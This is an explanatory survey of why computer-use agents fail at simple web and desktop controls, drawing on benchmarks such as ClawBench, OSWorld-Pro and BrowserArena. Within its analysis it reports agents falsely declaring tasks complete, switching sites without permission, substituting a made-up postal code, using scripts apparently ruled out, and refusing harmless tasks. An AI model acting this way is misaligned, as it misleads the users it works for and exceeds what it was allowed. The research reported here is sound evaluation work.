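Suppose an agent has to change the quantity of desk lamps in a stock table from 3 to 5. In many tables, a single click only selects a cell. To edit it, the user has to double-click, press Enter or use a pencil button, and the new value may not take effect until the user presses Enter or clicks a tick.

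Guan and colleagues found that agents usually identify the right row but then fail to open the cell for editing or to save the change in the way the table requires. They describe this as a lack of knowledge about how the control works, not trouble locating it.

In the record, the desk lamp row is highlighted, but no text box appears inside the cell. The agent types "5" and the cell still shows 3. If a text box had appeared and shown 5, but the cell had returned to 3 when the agent clicked elsewhere, the agent would have opened the cell correctly but failed to save the new value.

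A tester can check whether the agent lacks the procedure by adding one sentence to the instructions, such as "double-click a cell to edit it". If the agent then succeeds, that was the problem. If it still fails, the tester should check where the clicks landed and whether the harness sent a real double-click, since a page may treat two slow clicks as separate single clicks.

Similar problems affect other controls with a temporary mode. In rich text editors, where agents passed only 40.7% of tasks, they found the toolbar but couldn't keep the text selected while using the toolbar. With right-click menus, they found the correct item to click but then lost control of the menu that opened.

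### Which mistakes are most common

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) was an early attempt to count agents' mistakes by type. Li and Waldo built web controls that log every use, so that a program could tell which action had failed. They tested two agents on single controls and in a mock online shop. One agent, SeeAct, clicked links reliably in the single-control test but failed all 13 times it tried to open a search result in the shop. The log showed which action had failed but not why. Li and Waldo found out only by watching the runs that SeeAct was clicking the box around the link instead of the link itself.

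Guan and colleagues classified failures on a much larger scale. A program sorted 8,864 failed runs from five models, using features such as whether the agent had dragged anything or typed a value. Separately, GPT-5.4 classified 2,752 failed runs from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, based on their actions and screenshots.

| Main reason for failure | Program, five models | GPT-5.4, one model |
|---|---|---|
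| Calibration: right control, wrong value | 20.2% | No such category |
| Lost temporary state, such as an open panel or a selection | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Missing commit | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong target | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repetition with no clearer cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Missing procedure for the control | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failed drag | 4.3% | No such category |
| Wrong choice of value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
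| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The shares differ partly because the two sets of runs come from different models and partly because the categories differ. GPT-5.4 had no category for calibration or failed drags, which make up 24.5% of the program's labels, so it had to assign such runs to other categories. This probably explains some of its higher figures for wrong targets and missing procedures.

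The program also assumed a cause based on the type of control, so it treated a failed slider run as a calibration error unless the record pointed to another cause. The 20.2% therefore depends partly on how often agents failed on sliders and meters, which makes it weaker evidence about what went wrong in each run.

Neither set of labels is reliable enough to settle an individual case. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the 20 selected runs, it changed the category of five.

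By both methods, about a third of failures happened because a choice never took effect. Lost temporary state and missing commits together account for 31.5% of failures in the first set and 35.0% in the second. These two categories are hard to separate, because a panel that closes early also prevents the agent from committing, so their combined share is more trustworthy than either one alone.

An agent that chooses the wrong target on a crowded page but passes on a plain version of it probably has trouble picking out the right one. Moderate clutter lowered pass rates by 14.3 percentage points under pixel control, but by only 0.2 points when agents also had the accessibility tree.

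These shares apply to short tasks on single controls. In the longer OSWorld tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, 110 of the 204 failures came from faulty reasoning or control of the task, such as skipping a part or stopping too early. Another 36 came from misreading the screen, and 25 from clicking the wrong place or using the wrong kind of action. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, since forgetting to click Apply could count as stopping too early in Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

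### Why a loop is a symptom

In 55.8% of the 8,864 failed runs, the agent ended up repeating the same actions without making progress. Such a loop may fill most of the record, but it doesn't identify the cause of the failure. Loops were about equally common whatever the main reason for failure, occurring in roughly 48% to 67% of the runs in each category. For example, an agent tends to loop whether it can't calibrate a slider or can't open a table cell.

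In one case, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder the cards in a column to match a reference picture. It misread the picture as showing the column's current order, and spent all 20 steps reporting that the task was complete without ever trying to drag a card. Stopping the loop earlier would have saved time but would not have corrected the misreading.

When an agent is stuck in a loop, the tester should go back to the first action and find out why it failed. For example, if an agent tries to drag the same window splitter 15 times, the first attempt may have started three pixels to the left of the bar.

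The repetition is still a second problem. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) has a sensible rule for labelling agents' failed queries. It treats the first unsuccessful attempt as legitimate exploration and counts each repeat as a mistake, because by then the agent had seen that the approach didn't work. For the splitter, this rule separates the poor aim of the first drag from the agent's failure to try anything else.

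### Finding where a longer task stalls

The same approach works for longer tasks if they are first divided into parts. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Checking the subgoals shows how far each agent got, whereas a test that checks only the final file gives an agent zero whether it fails at the first subgoal or the ninth.

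Annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per task to label every step. Wang and colleagues used their labels to check whether a model could do this labeling instead. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second person. The model then graded all the agents.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The best result was 77.7%, from the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new tasks are also longer and use 3.45 applications on average, against 1.34 in OSWorld, so the lower scores don't mean that grading by subgoal is stricter.

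Subgoal scores also show differences between agents that whole-task scores don't. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% of tasks, almost the same as Claude Opus 5. But it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5, so Opus 5 typically left more of a task undone when it failed.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how often each kind of action made progress towards a subgoal.

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer movements | Keyboard |
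|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |

Dragging was less productive than clicking for all six models, though the gap was much smaller for the newer Opus models. These figures measure progress rather than accuracy, so a well-aimed click on a useless button counts against the agent. They also rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of progress at each step, which was much less reliable than its judgement of completed subgoals. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little, but the rise from 41.0% to 74.3% between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is probably real.

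Even a successful run can contain a long failure. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A test of the final result would have recorded a pass without showing those steps.

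## Finding out why an agent fails on a live website

When an agent fails on a test page, the fault usually lies with the agent or its harness. A live website may itself cause the failure by loading slowly, rejecting an entry or blocking automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed run on a live site mixes the agent's limitations with actions the site didn't allow or information it didn't provide. A tester has to separate these before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

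### What a live site adds

Suppose the agent from the earlier examples has to book the hotel room on a live website. A cookie banner covers the form. The list of rooms loads slowly and moves down the page when an advertisement appears above it. The form rejects a phone number that lacks a country code. The site requires the guest to log in, may run a bot check (a test meant to admit people and block automated visitors), and charges a card on the last click.

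Researchers can reproduce some of this trouble on a copy of a website. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once with a change such as a server error, a click that the page ignored or a false "Saved" message. The changes lowered six agents' scores by an average of 22.9 percentage points. For people, who tried 140 of the tasks, scores fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task.

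Slow pages did relatively little harm. Most agents' performance dropped more when they had to back out of a blocked route or check whether a change had gone through. In 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. A competent user could have worked around all of these problems, so the failures reflect the agents' limitations.

In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which covers 1,902 sites, agent-driven browsers met bot checks or other refusals on 5.3% to 8.1% of landing pages, about the same rate as automated browsers without an agent. A site whose home page loads may still refuse access to later pages. One browser without an agent met refusals on 0.2% of landing pages and 10.4% of the next five pages.

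Sites in some industries refuse agents more often than others. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 18.9% of all the sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites. So an agent that fails to book a hotel may never have reached the date picker.

### Three kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Example | What the record shows |
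|---|---|---|
| The agent could not do it | It picks the wrong date or can't close a cookie banner | The page is usable, but the agent's actions are wrong or have no effect |
| The site refused it | A bot check, an error page, or a login for which the agent has no account | The way forward is closed, whatever the agent clicks |
| The agent declined or stopped | It fills in an order and never places it | The page is ready for the next action, and the agent doesn't take it |

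A failure counts as inverted difficulty in the strict sense only if the agent was unable to do the task. People pass bot checks easily and agents often don't, but these checks are meant to keep automated visitors out, so a failure there means the site withheld permission. The agent might still have been able to fill in the form behind the check. Similarly, an agent that won't place an order may be able to click the button.

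*FocusMem* (2026) gives useful rules for deciding when the site is responsible for a failure. It is responsible if a page never loads, a login blocks content the task needs, or an unprompted pop-up stops the agent. It isn't responsible for a dialog that the agent's own click opened, a login page the agent chose to visit, or a run that used up its steps.

The rule on pop-ups is too generous for a comparison with people. A person can close a newsletter box in a second or two, so an agent that can't has failed at something people find easy. Except for bot checks, a better test is whether a person with the same account and information could have continued from the same screen.

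Sometimes a person couldn't have continued either. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page listed a nightly rate but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether it could afford the stay. If the agent stops there, it is right to do so, and the cause is the missing tax information.

Two kinds of failure can also occur together. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anthropic's Claude agent for the Chrome browser refused to attempt one type of bot check in 20 trials. The researchers recorded these trials as blocked. One could equally say that the agent declined, but either way the trials are not evidence that it was unable to pass the check.

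### ClawBench: everyday tasks on real sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind CUADebug, is the fullest study of such failures. It includes 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. Most earlier tests on live sites only had agents look things up, because a mistaken order or application would have real consequences. *CAP* (2026), another test on live sites, still leaves out purchases and emails for this reason.

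ClawBench makes such tasks safe by blocking the last step. An annotator first completes each task while software records the traffic between the browser and the site, then identifies the final request, the message that would place the order or send the application. When an agent triggers that request, the software saves its contents and stops it from reaching the site. Everything before it happens on the real website. In a check on all 153 human runs, the software blocked the right request every time.

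This works only if a single request finalizes the task, so the team left out tasks that didn't meet this condition. They also left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a government ID check.

Each agent received a fictional user's details, a working email address and 30 minutes. Its instructions gave it full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation. All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw.

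| | Tasks completed | Median browser actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 9.9 min |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 10.4 min |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 28.9 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 12.0 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 9.6 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 15.5 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.3 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.6 min |
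| Human reference | All | – | 4.4 min |

There were 68 tasks that no model completed, and no task that all eight models completed. Tasks were included in the test only after a person had completed them, so the human figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would succeed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge, comparing each agent's run with the human run. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of its own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For both models, the reviewers passed slightly more runs than the judge did, so there is no sign that it favoured its own runs.

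These percentages reflect whether sites blocked the agents as well as how well the agents did the tasks. The judge failed any agent that couldn't get through a bot check, which lowered the score in the same way as a badly filled form.

The harness also mattered a great deal. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, an indexed copy of the project's README, lists later results for the same tasks in a harness called Hermes. Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.9% of them and GPT-5.4 completed 25.5%, almost four times its earlier score. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94 tasks, nine more than the eight original models had completed between them. So at least nine of the 68 tasks that none of those eight had completed were possible for a model of that period, unless the sites had since become easier.

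The effect is even larger on a newer set of 130 tasks, where GLM-5.1 completed 34.6% in Hermes and none in OpenClaw. The best result in the README is 44.6%, for Claude Opus 4.7, though a stricter reading of the same runs gives 24.6%.

### How the ClawBench runs failed

Agents often took more actions when they failed than when they succeeded. Among runs that got started, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser actions in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 74 and 45. Many of the extra actions were repeated attempts to get through a bot check or reach the final submission, so allowing these agents more steps would probably have helped little. Harder tasks may also need more actions, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

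The words "got started" matter because many of Sonnet 4.6's failures must have been short. Its median across all 153 runs, including those that never got started, was only 61 actions.

The models also ended their runs in different ways. GLM-5 ran out of time in 69 runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131, taking no action for five minutes. GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself, and its median run sent no web requests. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, but they don't give a count, so we can't tell how many of GPT-5.4's early exits were refusals and how many were due to trouble with the harness. In either case, runs that never open a website provide no evidence about its controls.

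The team closely read 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6 and labelled the reasons for failure, giving some runs more than one label. The last column classifies these reasons using the three kinds described above.

| Reason | Runs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bot check | 8 | The site refused |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 | The agent stopped |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Unclear without the full record |
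| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | The agent could not do it |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 | The agent could not do it |
| Invented personal details | 2 | The agent could not do it |

Only nine of the 29 labels clearly indicate that the model couldn't do the task. The sample is small and comes from one model, but it shows that Sonnet's 66.7% failure rate would be a misleading measure of what share of everyday tasks were too hard for it.

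The runs that stopped early also need careful interpretation. Six of the eight models had many failures in which they reached the final confirmation but didn't submit. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation, but their main example supports a different reading. Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from a skincare shop. It put both in the basket, went to the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended after 173 seconds, with no decision to stop in the record.

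The record shows that the shop's page had sent a draft order with the address still blank, which triggered the blocking software. According to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, the harness shuts down the agent when that happens. The test itself may therefore have stopped a purchase that was going well. A tester should check what ended a run before concluding that the agent gave up.

A refusal by the site can lead to further mistakes. GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property website, and correctly recognised a bot check there. After several failed attempts to continue, it switched to another rental site without permission and submitted nothing there. The run counts as a refusal because the bot check caused the failure, but switching sites was GLM-5's own mistake, and it could have been more serious if the application had gone through.

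Passed runs are worth checking too. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes on an American site for a user who lived in Toronto. The form rejected the Canadian postal code, so Qwen entered one from New York and worked through about forty screens to reach the quotes. The judge passed the run. Qwen had handled the form well, but the quotes were based on a New York postal code instead of the user's own.

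The causes of failure differed in other live tests. Han sorted the outcomes of 100 tasks and found that 16 sites were unreachable from the test network. In another 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition. The agent was clearly unable to operate something on the page, such as a chart or an embedded frame, in only about four tasks. In three more, it made a wrong decision or never found the path it needed.

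In *BrowserForge* (2026), by contrast, a small model with about four billion parameters clicked the same unresponsive spot at least four times in 29 of 100 runs, while sites blocked it in nine. A weak agent may fail on the controls long before a site would block it, so blocking probably accounts for a larger share of failures as agents improve.

### A scheduling calendar

One ClawBench task shows how agents can fail at the same control in different ways. The agent had to create a poll on Doodle, a scheduling site, offering four one-hour slots for a five-person meeting, and invite the other four people.

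Qwen 3.5 first listed what the form required. It switched to the month view because moving through the calendar a week at a time would take too long. It then clicked a date and typed a time for each of the four slots. Finally, it created an account and sent the poll, about four and a half minutes after starting.

GPT-5.4 stayed in the weekly view, where a user marks a slot on a grid. It found that the grid's cells didn't appear as separate controls it could click reliably. It tried about a dozen scripts to operate the page's code directly instead of looking for another view. (Its instructions ruled out scripts, though perhaps only those run outside the browser.) None of the scripts selected a slot. GPT-5.4 reported that it was blocked, offered to use a different scheduling site and stopped.

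Gemini 3 Flash got stuck sending malformed instructions that the harness couldn't accept. It added the word "Inner" to the name of the same element about 108 times, and the harness returned the same error in 125 of the run's 163 turns. The model never requested a fresh view of the page during the 25-minute run.

GPT-5.4 eventually gave up, but its run belongs under inability because the page was usable and the agent had already failed to select a time. Gemini's run belongs there too, although it struggled with the harness's commands, so its failure is little evidence of how well it handles calendars. As with a single control, tracing a run back to the first obstacle explains the failure better than reading the last message in the record.

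Qwen's success also shows that the grid was avoidable. A tester who saw only GPT-5.4's run might have concluded that agents can't use Doodle, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task as well. Each model had only one attempt, so another run could have gone differently.

### Pop-up banners and direct navigation

In ClawBench, participants proposed the tasks and a model judged the runs. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public both to propose tasks and to judge the runs. Two randomly chosen models attempted each task on the live web, using the Browser-Use framework. The person who submitted the task then voted for the better agent and marked the steps that went wrong. Grouping the comments on those steps from 109 tasks produced a list of common problems, including bot checks, pop-up banners and direct navigation.

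To study banners, the team had GPT-4.1 write 80 tasks for agents to do on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. One of the five tested models, o4-mini, then read the records of the runs, including its own, and judged what each agent had done.

| | Noticed the banner | Closed it, when noticed | Reported the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
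| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | – | 53.8% |

Four of the five models noticed the banner at least half the time but rarely closed it, a much worse result than the 89% pass rate for overlays in ComponentBench. The models here are older, and the banner interrupted another task. These failures count as inability because a person could have carried on.

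DeepSeek-R1 couldn't see images and worked from a text list of the page's elements. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misled users by reporting success while the banner was still open. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a banner that covers a headline on the screen doesn't necessarily remove it from the text, so R1 may have found some of the answers without the banner getting in its way. The team recorded whether R1 reported success but didn't check whether its answers were right. R1 came first of the five in the public vote.

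Direct navigation means opening a web address the model supplies itself instead of searching for one. It can save a step, but it may take the agent to a site that is harder to use than one a search would have found. To see how often models do this, the team gave each one 100 trivia questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick searched Google every time. The model o4-mini searched 78 times, answered nine questions from memory and failed on 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 50 times and failed on the other 50.

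Only one of the 500 attempts went directly to a Wikipedia page. This probably understates the problem, because a trivia question doesn't name a website. When someone asks for the last train on a particular booking site, the agent can guess the site's address. Users' comments had pointed to direct navigation in tasks like this.

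## Telling apart the explanations for inverted difficulty

The record of a failed run can show that an agent overshot a slider, but not why a model that solves research problems in mathematics is bad at sliders. Researchers have proposed four kinds of cause: how human skills evolved, what data models learn from, which skills their training rewards, and how interfaces give feedback. Several of these could contribute at once, so a test is useful only where they would produce different results.

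### Evolution and unspoken knowledge

Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. He estimated that animals have been sensing and moving for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had time to refine the older skills, so people use them without effort. Reasoning feels hard because the brain is still bad at it. An engineer should therefore find reasoning easier to build than sensing and movement.

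Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't make it hard for AI. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept improving it. People differ little in such skills, and Erdil suggests that we call a task easy when the best people are not much better at it than everyone else. AI should therefore master a skill later if people with equal training differ less in it.

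This prediction does poorly within interfaces. Nearly everyone can click a button and drag a splitter, using the same eyes and hands. Yet Guan and colleagues found that agents did far better with buttons than with splitters, and often failed on plain drop-down lists, which take little dexterity. A drag requires a steadier hand than a click, but the harness provides that steadiness.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a related point in 1966 that doesn't depend on evolution. People can recognise a face or steer a car without being able to state the rules they follow. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why such work had been hard to automate. Programmers couldn't write instructions for it because nobody could state the rules.

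Today's models learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules for them, but they may still lack unspoken knowledge if people never recorded it. One way to check is to tell the agent the missing knowledge and see whether it improves. In the results reported earlier, brief advice helped GPT-6 Astra with an unusual dragging task, but describing the target in words barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash set controls on a phone screen.

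Sliders fit Polanyi's paradox rather badly. People may be unable to say how they know where to stop dragging, but an agent doesn't have to imitate them. It can calculate where the handle belongs, which is trivial arithmetic for these models, but it has to measure the track in the screenshot correctly.

### Few recorded movements

The data explanation starts from the fact that people publish proofs and code, often with the reasoning behind them, but normally leave no record of their pointer movements.

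Bout and colleagues compared the public datasets for training agents. The largest for clicking covers over 13 million interface elements. The largest earlier one for dragging had 161,000 examples, about an eightieth as many, and all of them involved selecting text. But drags are not rare in real use. Successful runs included at least one drag in 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks and in 96 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks. AndroidWorld is a similar test for phones, where even opening the list of apps usually takes a swipe.

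Other researchers make the same complaint about computer use as a whole. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, describe existing datasets as narrow, static and expensive to label, and *Video2GUI* (2026) also says their limited size and variety have slowed progress. *CUA-Suite* (2026) includes what its makers call the largest open collection of expert recordings of desktop work, which is about 55 hours long.

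The internet has millions of screen-recorded tutorials, but the videos don't come with a list of the user's actions. Song and colleagues trained a model to infer each action from the screens before and after it, which gave them more than 53,000 example runs. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a similar method that extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. This method mainly recovers click positions and typed text, so it may help less with dragging.

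These counts cover only public data, and the companies behind the leading models may have much more. If missing examples are the main cause, agents should do worse on actions that are rare in the data, and training on examples of those actions should quickly improve even a small model.

### Answers that a program can check

The reward explanation concerns a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called training on automatically checked answers the major new stage of 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes.

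In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions: people must agree on what counts as a good answer, and a check must be quick, work on many answers at once, track real quality closely and, ideally, give a graded score. In *Verifiability*, published that November, Karpathy similarly argued that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Both expected AI's abilities to be uneven as a result, with mathematics and code far ahead.

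But setting a slider to $80 meets all five of Wei's conditions. Everyone agrees on what $80 means, a program can read the value instantly on thousands of pages at once, and the distance from $80 gives a graded score. If ease of checking decided what AI learns first, agents should have mastered sliders long before research mathematics.

According to a summary carried by MarketNews, Karpathy has since added a second factor, which is how much attention a skill gets in training. The explanation can still hold with this addition, but we can no longer use it to predict which skills will lag unless we know what the companies trained on.

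Real desktop programs also rarely give a reliable signal that a task is complete, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out, so someone has to build practice pages with checkers or find another way to score attempts. The slider case is therefore compatible with a version of the reward explanation in which agents could have practised these controls with automatic scoring but mostly didn't.

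### What targeted training changed

If data or rewards are at fault, training on the controls that agents handle poorly should help quickly. Bout and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether missing examples are the cause. Training on their examples of drags raised a small Qwen model's score on sliders from 4.8% to 62.8%, a gain from data alone.

The number of examples doesn't explain the size of the gains, though. Sliders improved most with the fewest examples (571,350), while spreadsheet cells gained only 13 points with 996,632. A grid of near-identical cells may be harder to read than a single track. If so, more examples of the same kind would bring slower progress on cells.

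The gain from slider training would also probably be smaller on an unfamiliar website, because the practice and test sliders came from the same generator. It produces six kinds of page in three visual styles each, and the two sets share these designs, although no exact page appears in both.

Srivastava and colleagues trained two Qwen models in two stages, then tested them on real websites. The models first learned from about 12,000 example runs by stronger models. They then practised on 1,059 tasks, mostly or entirely on artificial pages, with a program scoring each attempt. The short tasks in the final test include using date pickers, menus, forms and sliders.

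| Model | Before training | After examples | After scored practice too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.7% | 27.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.3% | 48.3% | 52.3% |

Examples brought most of the improvement for both models, which seems to favour the data explanation over the reward one. But the scored practice came after the examples had already removed many of the failures, and it used far fewer tasks. The examples also came from models whose makers may have trained them with rewards, so some of what the Qwen models copied could itself have come from scored practice.

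Practice on artificial pages didn't always carry over to real ones. On the development set, it raised the smaller model's score on artificial pages from 70.6% to 78.1% but left its score on real pages at about 54%. The larger model gained nine points on both kinds of page. Srivastava and colleagues reported substantial gains in form filling, menus, tables and date pickers, but didn't list sliders among them.

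They attribute the gains from practice partly to better aim at small elements. But the fully trained 72B model scored lower than the original on ScreenSpot V2, a separate test of pointing at named elements (82.4% against 88.1%), so better aim can't explain all of its improvement over the original. It must also have learned something else, such as the procedures that particular controls require.

Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asked how far gains on automatically graded tasks would spill over to others. There was some spillover here, as the trained 72B model rose from 15.7% to 26.8% on WebArena, a test of longer jobs on websites. But these skills are closely related, so we can't tell from this result whether training a model on mathematics would also make it better at using sliders.

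General training on interfaces can leave these weaknesses in place. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had this training, passed 10.3% of the real-website test, while Srivastava and colleagues' model of similar size reached 27.3% after learning from examples of short tasks. *ComputerRL* (2025) reports a rise from 10.8% to 27.2% on OSWorld's multi-application workflows over several stages of training. This shows that training can help with long jobs, but it is weak evidence about whether training helps agents operate controls, because agents in that system could also call programs' functions directly.

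These gains are consistent with the evolutionary explanation, because Erdil expects large amounts of data to make up for learning methods that are worse than the brain's. Most people can probably use a slider after a few tries, but the Qwen model still missed more than a third of its targets after training on more than half a million slider examples. The comparison isn't exact, because a person can watch the handle and correct the movement before letting go.

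### Still pictures and missing feedback

The feedback explanation rests on that difference. Hu, Lin and Shou (2025) argue in *ShowUI-π* that dragging requires continuous watching and adjustment, which an agent can't do if it specifies both endpoints before the drag begins. People designed sliders and splitters for users who watch the screen and adjust their hand movements throughout the drag.

Before testing this, we have to rule out the simpler explanation that agents just misread the screen. If that were the cause, giving them a text list of the page's elements (the accessibility tree) should fix most of the failures. It doesn't for sliders and other precision controls, where Guan and colleagues measured a pass rate of 53.8% with the accessibility tree and 56.2% under pixel control.

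This comparison puts the tree at some disadvantage, because it changes how the agent acts as well as what it sees. A slider's identifier in the tree doesn't specify a point a sixth of the way along it. Comparing the tree with numbered marks avoids this problem, since the agent refers to elements by identifier in both. The pass rates on precision controls were 53.8% with the tree and 53.9% with the marks, so the text list made almost no difference when the form of action stayed the same.

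For drag-and-drop tasks, such as moving cards between columns, the same comparison gives 72.1% with the tree and 31.8% with marks. Some of that gap may come from the marks covering part of the picture, but reading the screen still seems to be an obstacle to moving cards. It doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to setting sliders.

To supply the missing feedback, Hu and colleagues built a small model that treats a drag as a series of short pointer movements. During the drag, it receives updated views of the screen and predicts the next stretch of the path. On their test of 505 drags, which includes rotating shapes in PowerPoint and handwriting, it scored 26.98, compared with 22.18 for Google's Gemini-2.5-CUA and 13.27 for OpenAI's Operator.

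This result is encouraging for a model with only 450 million parameters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The model had also trained on 20,000 drags from the same five kinds of task as the test, so it may have done better because of that training. A cleaner experiment would train one model on one set of drags and vary only whether it sees the screen before releasing the button.

Two other results count against a strong version of the feedback explanation. Bout and colleagues' trained model set 62.8% of sliders from a single still picture, so continuous feedback isn't necessary for most sliders of that kind. The agents in Guan and colleagues' study did get feedback, though slowly, from the screenshot after each step. In the load-meter example, the screenshots showed that the bar had stopped far short of 42%, but GPT-5.4 mini's nudges kept getting smaller.

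Many agents therefore seem to have trouble using the feedback they get, possibly because of how they were trained. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* notes that models trained to imitate demonstrations often struggle when a task requires recovering from errors. A recording of a perfect drag, for example, contains no correction to imitate. With reinforcement learning, a model can miss, try again and be rewarded for eventually succeeding.

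Another useful test would have people work through the same interface as agents. They would set sliders by naming a start and an end point, and would see only a screenshot after each attempt. Their results would show how much of their advantage comes from the interface. If they became nearly as slow and inaccurate as agents, it would be misleading to call the original task equally available to both.

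### Whether "easy" only means "practised"

All four explanations are open to the objection that inverted difficulty might come from comparing practised people with unpractised agents. The people who find sliders easy have usually used computers for years, and someone holding a mouse for the first time may well struggle.

This is partly right, and it strengthens the data explanation by applying it to people as well. The inversion remains, because "human-easy" describes how well people do on a task, whatever the reason they do well. It also probably doesn't explain the contrast between sliders and research mathematics. Erdil proposes comparing people after equal training time, and by that standard the two differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner might need an afternoon to get comfortable with a mouse, while most people would not prove a new theorem after years of study.

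Practice more plausibly explains smaller differences, such as the one between a slider and a date picker. To measure its effect, researchers would have to record beginners learning both, but the human recordings in these studies come mostly from people who already knew how to use a computer.

A different objection, from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring an image's brightness, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty looks inverted. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* likewise concludes that human and computer difficulty are poorly aligned, not opposite.

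ComponentBench partly answers this objection. Its nine inverted controls came from a broad inventory, not a collection of known failures, so selective reporting can't explain them. Narayanan's general claim still holds, since agents passed at least 59% of tasks for 82 of the 97 types.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

The evidence counts most clearly against the simplest versions of the explanations. Misreading the screen can't be the main reason agents fail on sliders, and how easily a result can be checked can't by itself determine which skills agents learn first. Evolution doesn't explain why agents click so much better than they drag, though it may explain why people pick up these controls so quickly.

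A lack of targeted training fits the results best. It explains why a small model could overtake much larger ones on sliders after training on drags. It would also explain why leading models improved quickly at plain dragging, although their developers haven't said what they changed.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether agents fail mainly because they lacked examples or because they lacked scored practice. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same pages with the same amount of computing, giving some copies only demonstrations and others only scored attempts. The test should include sliders that respond in unfamiliar ways, because a model that had only memorised where to let go would miss on its first attempt and then have to correct itself.

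## Choosing a remedy

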